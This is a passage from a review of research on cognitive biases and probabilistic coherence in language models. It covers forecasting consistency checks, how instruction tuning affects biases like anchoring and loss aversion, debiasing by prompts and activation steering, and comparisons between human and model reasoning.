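Coherence tests become more valuable as AI systems get better, because fewer people can judge whether their answers are right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) started with chess, where computers already play far better than any person. They tested the engine Leela on positions that must be equally good for the player. For example, if there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating the board makes no difference to the game.

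Leela was usually consistent. On a scale where a certain loss is −1 and a certain win is 1, its evaluations changed by more than 0.5 for only about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). But some of those errors were huge. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but after Black made that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The rules Fluri and colleagues used come from chess, not psychology, so they can reveal errors that no person would make. This answers part of Lopes's complaint that researchers choose problems because they fool people.

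For forecasting, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events years ahead and checked the answers for four kinds of consistency. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 1. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Some quantities can only move one way, so a forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for 2032 shouldn't be slower than the one for 2028. The answers should also obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on scales from 0 to 1.

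| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had improved on everything except the most complex check. However, they used a different scale for the last row, Bayes' rule. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the rule, so a difference of 0.04 counts as 0.2. If a model says that P(A given B) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.4, P(B given A) is 0.6 and P(A) is 0.4, the two sides are 0.20 and 0.24, which is at the limit. In the first two rows, the probabilities themselves must differ by 0.2 to reach the limit. Bayes' rule may still have been harder for GPT-4, but the table can't show how much harder.

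They also asked GPT-3.5 to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse. Hardly any lawyers would defend that pair of decisions, even though they may disagree about who should get bail.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solved the problem of different scales by measuring every inconsistency as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy or sell bets at matching prices. You can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. You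 collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, so you make at least 20 cents whoever wins.

Their actual measure uses a market whose prices move as people bet. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as their threshold for a violation. For p = 0.01 and q = 0.89 it is about 0.057, even though the total is again off by 0.1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1 because a 1% chance is very different from an 11% chance, whereas 50% and 60% are fairly similar.

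They checked ten rules, including the identity about "and" and "or". In tests based on questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke that identity 65% of the time and the rule about an event and its opposite 58% of the time. It gave inconsistent answers to reworded questions in 56% of tests. Its ability to write out its reasoning had not made its answers coherent across separate conversations.

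### Why coherent answers can be false

A coherence test can show that some answers are wrong, but answers can pass it and still be wrong. In Zhu and Griffiths's example, a person who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 40% chance of landing tails is coherent but mistaken.

A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and rewording. It also satisfies the identity, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5. It fails others, such as the multiplication rule, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

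This may partly explain why some checks predict accuracy much better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared distance between its probabilities and what happened. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation was 0.92 for the multiplication rule and only 0.20 for the identity. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions based on news articles, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the forecasting-website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Some of the overall correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate.

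Even if incoherence goes with inaccuracy, removing it may not improve a forecast. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers until nobody could profit from the inconsistencies between them. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they didn't become reliably more accurate.

This is consistent with de Finetti's proof that some coherent set of probabilities always scores better than an incoherent one, because his result is about the total score for the whole set. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite a 30% chance. We can make these coherent by lowering them to 80% and 20%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, as the proof implies. But the forecast for the event itself gets worse, dropping from 90% to 80%, and users may need only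 that forecast.

Coherent probabilities don't guarantee sensible decisions either. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng showed models positive images unrelated to the investments they were choosing between. The models' probability estimates barely changed and stayed close to what Bayes' rule required, but the models chose the risky investment 16.8 percentage points more often. A test of their probabilities alone would not have revealed this change.

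## Experiments on where model biases come from and what reduces them

Testing a finished model can show that it has a bias, but not which stage of training produced it. To find out, researchers have compared models before and after a stage of training, or trained the same model on different data. They have also tried to reduce biases by changing the prompt or altering a model's calculations as it runs.

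### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. This further training is called instruction tuning. One test used a pair of choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article. People tend to prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Let u(x) be the value of x dollars to a person, with u(0) = 0. In expected utility theory, taking the sure $3,000 implies

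u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Taking the 20% chance implies 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), which is the same as

u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000).

One test measured the *certainty effect*, the extra weight people give to a sure outcome. Another measured *belief bias*, the influence of a conclusion's believability on judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. People reject an invalid argument more readily when they disbelieve its conclusion.

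The table gives the change in each score after tuning. A certainty score of 0.20 would mean a model chose the $3,000 option 20 percentage points more often when that option was certain. The belief score is how much more often a model correctly rejected invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than invalid arguments about invented things.

| Models compared | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
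|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and its successor text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

All six scores rose, though the change in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 on human ratings, so instruction tuning may not explain all of its increase.

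Pretrained models' low bias scores may have causes other than good reasoning. In a test with products to choose from, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, and a model that ignores the content of the options can't show a human-like bias. Pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's, when the prompt began with examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one. Mistral may already have had the bias and needed only a prompt that made clear the task was to make a choice.

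### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. For example, tuned OLMo had a certainty score of −0.13, while tuned T5 scored 0.17. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, a method they call *cross-tuning*. A bias should move with the instruction data if it comes from tuning, and stay with the model if it comes from pretraining.

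They repeated each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed, a number that settles such things as the order of the training examples. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg's test battery, and treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They could then ask whether models with the same pretraining were closer together than models with the same tuning data. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is

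(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's average distance from others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The average was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random.

On the tests where OLMo and T5 started with opposite biases, most of the cross-tuned models also kept the direction of their pretrained model's bias. The researchers found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

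Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of tuning data, but its silhouette score of 0.104 is low. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, compared with 4% for tuning data. Much of the variation between models had other causes, including the random seed. "Pretraining" also covers every difference between OLMo and T5, which have different designs, sizes and training text.

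These results are compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' earlier study, because tuning can bring out a bias whatever data the developer uses, while pretraining has more influence on which biases appear. But the experiment swapped only examples of instructions and answers. It didn't test the training that produces reasoning models, which could change biases more.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examined whether tuning also changes how a model arrives at an anchored answer, which bias scores don't show. It compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their instruction-tuned versions on 100 estimation questions. The questions were multiple-choice so that the researchers could trace, inside the model, how an anchor affects the score of each answer letter. This format makes the tracing easier, but an anchor might act differently when a model writes a number freely.

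### Copying people's choices

A model can also pick up a bias from a description of human behaviour in its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one to one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people treat the two differently and prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a gamble that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The gamble was always worth 10, so a sure 10 was equally good and a sure 5 was half as good.

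When the sure amount was 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the currency people preferred but not in the other. When it was 5, 17% still did. Copying this preference is expensive, but it isn't always foolish, since people might have an unstated reason to prefer Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a second experiment, in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make that choice, so it isn't evidence that people like Tenits better. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred them.

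Yechiam and Tarabeih call this inference illogical, but the prompt partly supported it. It began with the statement that people treat the currencies differently, and one of its examples was a preference for 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas. People who make that choice can't value a Tana at more than about 1.5% above a Tenit. Since that rules out a strong preference for Tanas, a preference for Tenits is the better guess if people do treat the currencies differently. A human reader who expected the examples to be relevant would probably draw the same conclusion. The models' choice to give up money for a currency of equal value is harder to defend.

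The next experiments tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about an invented study of coin tosses where people could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7, then offered the models the same tosses. Qwen's average loss-aversion coefficient was 1.74 when the people in the study were loss-averse and about 0.93 when they tended to give gains more weight than losses. GPT-4o's coefficient changed in the same direction, but by less. Whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference.

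Finally, they gave the models the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion. Brown and colleagues had reported an average human coefficient of 1.96, Walasek and colleagues 1.31, and Yechiam and Zeif 1.07. Yechiam is thus a party to the dispute about how loss-averse people are. The models' coefficients followed the same order. GPT-4o's was 1.79 with the Brown abstract and 1.04 with the Yechiam and Zeif abstract, while Qwen's were 1.17 and 1.05. With the full papers, GPT-4o's were 1.52 and 1.08.

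Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers on bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. A model trained on a paper reporting that people are loss-averse can become loss-averse too, even though the paper describes loss aversion as a bias.

The experiment doesn't show that this happens in training. The researchers put each paper in the prompt and told the model to answer using "only" the information provided. A text about how people gamble gives no basis for accepting or refusing a bet except what those people do, so the model could reasonably have taken the instruction as a request to answer as they would. In training, a paper is a tiny part of the text, and a model can learn that people are loss-averse without acting that way itself.

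In the control condition, with no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient was only 1.09, although its training text almost certainly included many accounts of loss aversion and of Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25. This is evidence against a strong effect of training. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with papers on loss aversion and one without, and offer both the same bets. The results still matter for systems that add retrieved documents to the prompt. A financial adviser built on GPT-4o might become more cautious because it retrieved a paper about cautious investors.

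### Warnings

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, an October 2026 paper described in Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), Zaynab Shahid tested whether warning a model about a bias reduces it. She used three models that anyone can download, and half of the prompts named the bias, defined it and told the model to resist it. Without a warning, estimates were 1.9 times as large after a high anchor as after a low one. With a warning they were 1.6 times as large, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Describing options as gains raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without a warning and by 54 with one. Shahid used only ten scenarios for each bias, so she could have missed a moderate reduction in anchoring, but the warning clearly did not remove the framing effect.

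An earlier study, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024), was more encouraging. It found that a prompt called AwaRe reduced the influence of six biases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while another, SoPro, had little effect.

Warnings helped somewhat when Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model negotiate prices in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*. In one version, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In another, they also warned the buyer about this tactic. The table converts the average outcomes to a sale in which the buyer hopes to pay $100 and the seller hopes to get $200.

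| Model | No tactic | High opening price | High opening price, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $195 |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
| Llama 3 | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 | $169 | $197 | $183 |

The warning reduced the buyer's loss by about a sixth for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5. Anchoring may not have caused all of the loss, since a seller told to open high may also bargain harder afterwards.

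General advice to be careful did worse. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, measured the share of questions on which anchors had a clear effect. Telling the models to think carefully raised it slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. Giving them another turn to improve their answers raised it to 38.4% and 48.0%. These results are discouraging for the proposal in *Could you be wrong* (2025) to ask a model "could you be wrong?" after it answers. That paper points out that ChatGPT-4o could recognise a bias in its own output, but a model that can do this may still be unable to correct its answer.

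The effect of a prompt also depends on the bias. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight biases in 45 models and found that more detailed prompts reduced most of them, by up to 14.9%, but made one worse by up to 8.8%. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *CogBias* (2026), instructions to avoid bias greatly reduced three models' tendency to choose whichever option came first. The same approach reduced accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgement biases that included anchoring and base-rate neglect.

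One possible reason is that an instruction to ignore the order of a list is complete, whereas "don't be influenced by the anchor" doesn't specify how far a model should move its estimate, so it could move it too far. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside and estimate how likely it had been. People usually overestimate this probability, which is called hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at two levels of reasoning, instead gave slightly lower probabilities than when they weren't given the outcome. Jhang could not establish the cause, but removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 percentage points.

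### Several estimates and different formats

Jhang mainly tested whether asking for several estimates at once helps. Averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy, so Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. When Jhang asked for a single estimate, the model answered 2%.

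The five-estimate method did not help consistently. On questions with a random anchor, it reduced Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang had specified 45 tests in advance, not all of them about this method, and 11 showed an effect. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120B already had information that an outcome had happened, asking for five estimates of the outcome's probability moved the average answer 10.7 points further from 100%. The same change made Claude Sonnet 5.5 more accurate by 4.2 points.

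There is a statistical reason not to expect much. Suppose that n estimates share a constant error b, that each also has a random error with variance σ², and that the random errors have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Averaging a model's estimates reduces their variance but not their bias, which is a constant error. If the correlation between estimates (ρ) is 0.8, averaging five of them reduces the variance by only 16%. A model that writes five estimates in one answer can see the earlier ones as it writes the rest, so those estimates may be correlated.

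This explains why the estimates didn't improve, but not why they got worse. In a follow-up, Jhang found that asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Using those weights instead of a simple average changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself had made the estimates worse.

Asking related questions together was more promising. When Jhang asked for the probabilities of B and of "B and A" in one prompt instead of separately, the probability of "B and A" fell by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to that of B in four of the six model setups. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer all of their coin-toss questions at once, the description of human behaviour affected its answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not lower the average payoff. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's result with combined gambles, where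 everyone chose the better pair once they saw the totals side by side.

Natural frequencies, the counts that help people with problems like the mammogram question, were hard to test as a remedy for base-rate neglect because the models now showed little of it. Jhang wrote problems about tests of known accuracy and varied the base rate. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, for example, the correct probability after a positive result is 8.3% for a base rate of 1% and 50% for a base rate of 10%. In early trials, all six setups followed Bayes' rule so closely that Jhang dropped the planned tests of base-rate neglect.

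Those problems set out the numbers clearly. When Jhang put similar information into a story, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was wrong by 10.9 points on average. Its error fell to 6.4 points when it had to work through the update explicitly. Each version had only four problems, but the result suggests that spelling out the calculation may help more than asking for additional guesses.

### Does reasoning reduce anchoring?

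Reasoning models write out such steps without being asked, and two studies found less anchoring in them. Huang and colleagues used 60 questions with a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They used another 40 with an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. The table gives the share of questions on which anchoring was both statistically significant and large.

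| Model | Comparison with anchor | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The reasoning models had the lowest overall shares of the 11 models tested, but their advantage over GPT-4o was small. On the comparison questions, DeepSeek-R1 showed clear anchoring on 19 of 60 and GPT-4o on 22. The researchers also asked Qwen3 each question 30 times instead of 100 to save money, which made it harder for an effect to reach statistical significance.

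Takenami and colleagues tested different buyers against the same seller. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, lost less than the other buyers when the seller opened with a high price. However, the experiment compared different models rather than one model with its reasoning turned on and off.

Lou and Sun (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict both studies. According to Jhang's summary, anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models, and neither step-by-step prompts nor instructions to ignore the anchor removed it. But according to Aksoy's 2025 review of the paper, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, none of which is a reasoning model. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step isn't the same as training a model to reason on problems with checkable answers. GPT-4o was also anchored on more than a third of Huang's comparison questions, so the two sets of results agree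 fairly well where they overlap.

The tasks also differed. Huang and colleagues describe Lou and Sun's anchors as facts and expert opinions. Someone who doesn't know an answer should move towards an expert's estimate, and thinking longer gives them no reason to ignore it. A random number deserves no weight, so better reasoning should reduce its effect. Some of the anchoring that Lou and Sun could not remove may therefore have been a sensible use of evidence.

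Differences in models and tasks are enough to explain the disagreement, but these studies don't show how much each contributes. Jhang took a first step by presenting the same numbers either as random or as coming from a reliable source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions for a proper test. Random anchors had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5, while Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning turned off, shifted almost as much as the anchors did. This fits the idea that reasoning protects against random anchors, but Qwen3-8B is also a much smaller and older model. A study would separate these explanations if it tested one model with and without reasoning, using both kinds of anchor and questions the model can only partly answer.

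### Changing a model's internal activations

Researchers who can run a model on their own computers can also intervene in its calculations. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way from the prompt to the answer. For *CogBias*, researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging the model to trust a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and took the difference, v. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of this difference from its activations h:

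new h = h − α × v,

where α sets the strength of the change. This technique is called activation steering. At the best settings, it reduced the share of biased answers by between 26% and 32%.

Before steering, the researchers had trained a simple classifier to identify from the activations which of the two kinds of prompt the model had received, and it was right 97.8% of the time. They took this as evidence that the models represent cognitive biases internally. But the prompts also differed in what they told the model to do, so the classifier may have detected the instruction instead of the bias. An earlier version of the test had failed for a similar reason, because only one of the two prompts told the model to avoid bias.

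A more serious problem is that subtracting a random direction, as a control, also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions learned for one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from disturbing the models' calculations, not from removing anything specific to a bias. The disturbance had little effect on Llama's performance on 25 other benchmarks, but the settings that best reduced Qwen's judgement biases lowered its performance by 19 percentage points.

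## Comparing how people and models arrive at similar answers

Psychologists have used warnings, repeated estimates and natural frequencies to correct human errors. Anyone who tries these remedies on a language model is assuming that the model goes wrong for the same reasons as people. The usual argument for calling a model biased in the way people are has three steps:

1. The model's answers show the same pattern as people's answers.
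2. In people, a particular heuristic produces that pattern.
3. So the model uses the same heuristic, and it will fail where people fail.

The argument works only if other processes are unlikely to produce the same pattern. Let H be the hypothesis that the model uses the human heuristic, and D the hypothesis that it does something different. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | pattern) / P(D | pattern) = (P(pattern | H) / P(pattern | D)) × (P(H) / P(D)).

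If the heuristic would produce the pattern 95% of the time and a different process would produce it 90% of the time, seeing the pattern raises the odds that the model uses the heuristic by only about 6%. Tversky and Kahneman faced the same problem with people and dealt with it by looking for details that rival explanations didn't predict. For example, conjunction errors almost disappeared when they left out the description of Linda. Researchers can do something similar with models if they look at more than the overall percentages.

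### Learning from wins and losses

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had 110 people and two language models each choose between options A and B 100 times. They were not told the odds, but after each choice they saw the results of both options. In one version, A always gives 0 points, while B wins 1 point 90% of the time and loses 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. Another version reverses the signs, so B usually loses 1 point but sometimes wins 10, for an average gain of 0.1 points.

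People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight when they choose. Prospect theory predicts the opposite for choices where people can read the odds. The table shows how often people and models chose B when the models had the full history of the game in every prompt. The last column gives the expected rate for a player who always picks the option that paid more in the previous round.

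| Option B | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Previous-round rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually wins 1, sometimes loses 10 | 71% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| Usually loses 1, sometimes wins 10 | 28% | 16% | 33% | 10% |

People and models both preferred the worse option in each of the four versions of the game. The previous-round rule produces the same preference without any judgement about how likely a rare event is. Across the four versions, the models' choices agreed with this rule 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the format, compared with 67% for people.

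People and models differed more clearly in the order of their choices. After B lost 10 points, the models avoided it for one round and then went back to it. People were least put off by the loss three rounds later, then gradually became more cautious, as if another loss were due. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, even to an option that would have just lost. After choosing A, they switched to B 48% of the time if they saw that B would have won a point, and 58% of the time if they saw that it would have lost 10. None of the models showed this pattern.

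Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in the payoffs, which didn't help because there weren't any. They expect that people would notice if the payoffs alternated and that the models would miss it, though they haven't tested this. People and models differed similarly in another version of their game, where in each round either A paid 6 points or B paid 9, with equal chances. B is much better on average, but it pays in only half the rounds, so the previous-round rule picks it only half the time. People chose B 65% of the time, while GPT-4o mini chose it 51% or 53% of the time, depending on the format.

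Both were small models from 2024 that had to answer with a single letter. A model that could reason before answering might add up the payoffs. The experiment is a poor guide to current models, but it is a clear case of different processes producing similar averages.

### Believable conclusions

Sometimes a closer look shows more agreement between people and models, as with belief bias. Most people can see that this argument is invalid: all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. If we replace "are professors" with "write essays", the argument is still invalid, but many people accept it because they believe the conclusion.

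In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and several language models. Both people and models were too ready to accept arguments with believable conclusions. Even among problems of the same type, the ones people got wrong more often tended to be harder for the models. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer, as measured by the gap in probability between their top two answers.

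These details make it less likely that the averages matched by coincidence. But the similarity was weaker on Wason's card puzzle. People again tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. The larger models were right more often than people, and when models were wrong, they were more likely than people to choose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, as GPT-3 did with the K. The difference in errors depended partly on how the answers were scored. Lampinen and colleagues had adjusted the models' probabilities because some answers are more likely in any context, and without this adjustment some of the errors looked more human.

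They suggest two possible origins for the shared bias. Models may copy faulty arguments from their training text, or they may rely on believability for the same reason people do, because most of what they encounter is believable and relying on it usually helps. In the second case, it would be fair to call what the model has learned a "heuristic". An experiment could test these explanations by removing people's faulty arguments from the training text. That should weaken the bias if models copy it from those arguments, but not if they learn it because most statements they see are believable.

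### Crowds that know too much

Some researchers want to use models in place of human participants, so matching people on average isn't enough. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had models continue the written record of an experiment, with a different named participant each time. In their version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 real participants. Because a model might recognise such a famous experiment, they also wrote a new scenario with the same structure.

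They then asked simulated crowds for facts such as the melting point of aluminium. A real crowd's combined answer is often accurate even though its members' individual answers are not. When 787 people guessed the weight of an ox in Francis Galton's classic example, the median guess was within 1% of the truth, but the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. With the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer. The median answer of a simulated crowd could therefore match that of a real crowd almost perfectly, even though hardly any real person would answer as the simulated people did.

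Aher and colleagues call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that it comes from training models to be truthful. It could cause practical problems if, for example, a science tutor based on such a model expected every student to know that aluminium melts at 660°C. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, sensibly distinguish between using models to draw conclusions about people and studying the models themselves. Researchers doing the former have to show that the models resemble people, but when the models are the subject, a difference from people is as informative as a match.

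### Stronger biases and a new one

A model can also share a human bias but show it much more strongly. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People have an *omission bias*, a preference for causing harm by doing nothing rather than by acting, and the models' bias was stronger. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

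The models also had a bias that people share only slightly, if at all. Their advice depended on how a yes-or-no question was worded. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. It would be contradictory to answer "no" both to "Should you leave the call to help?" and to "Should you stay on the call rather than help?" Cheung and colleagues tested for this bias with everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Rewording the question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

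The researchers also looked for the cause of these biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. A version with only the first stage of training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments. This suggests that the training that turned Llama into a chatbot produced the biases. People's omission bias has a different cause, so the models' bias may respond to different remedies and appear in different situations. However, the comparison used only one family of models.

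### A double standard about base rates

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, studied an inconsistency that Cao and colleagues found in people in 2019. People use base rates when they estimate whether a man or a woman is more likely to be a doctor, but they condemn others for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji ran both parts of the experiment on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 840 times each.

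Each model first estimated the chance that the man, rather than the woman, in an airline crew was the pilot, and revised its estimate after being told that one of them had talked to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it was told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Claude rated the statement 1 for fairness and justness every time.

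This looks like the human double standard in a more extreme form, but the models' other answers complicate the comparison. In a separate experiment, they almost always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, whereas people thought that some do. To see why this matters, imagine a hospital where 60% of the men and 20% of the women are doctors, the rest are nurses, and half the doctors perform surgery. If 5% of nurses also do, the probability that the man is a doctor is

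(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94,

while for the woman it is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71.

Person X would be right. But if nurses never perform surgery, the second term in each denominator is zero and both probabilities are 1, so the man and the woman are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' low accuracy ratings were therefore consistent with their own estimates, while people's low ratings were inconsistent with theirs.

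This doesn't excuse all of the ratings, since a mistake about surgery isn't necessarily unfair. It also doesn't explain the results of a pilot study about other jobs, in which the models condemned Person X just as strongly for assuming that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done so. Base rates are relevant there because plenty of people who carve pigs aren't butchers. People judged Person X less harshly for assumptions about such jobs, and their ratings for construction workers weren't clearly negative.

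The models' ratings also didn't reliably predict what they would do. In another pilot study, each model could give Person X up to 30 imaginary cents. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who used base rates and 15 cents to one who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents, respectively. In the original study, people gave less real money to the Person X who used base rates, so Claude's allocations were more like people's than GPT-4o's were, even though Claude's ratings were less like people's.

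### Centaur and the value of prediction

Centaur is the strongest evidence that a language model can match human behaviour in detail. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote each experiment out as text. They then created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each person chose. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

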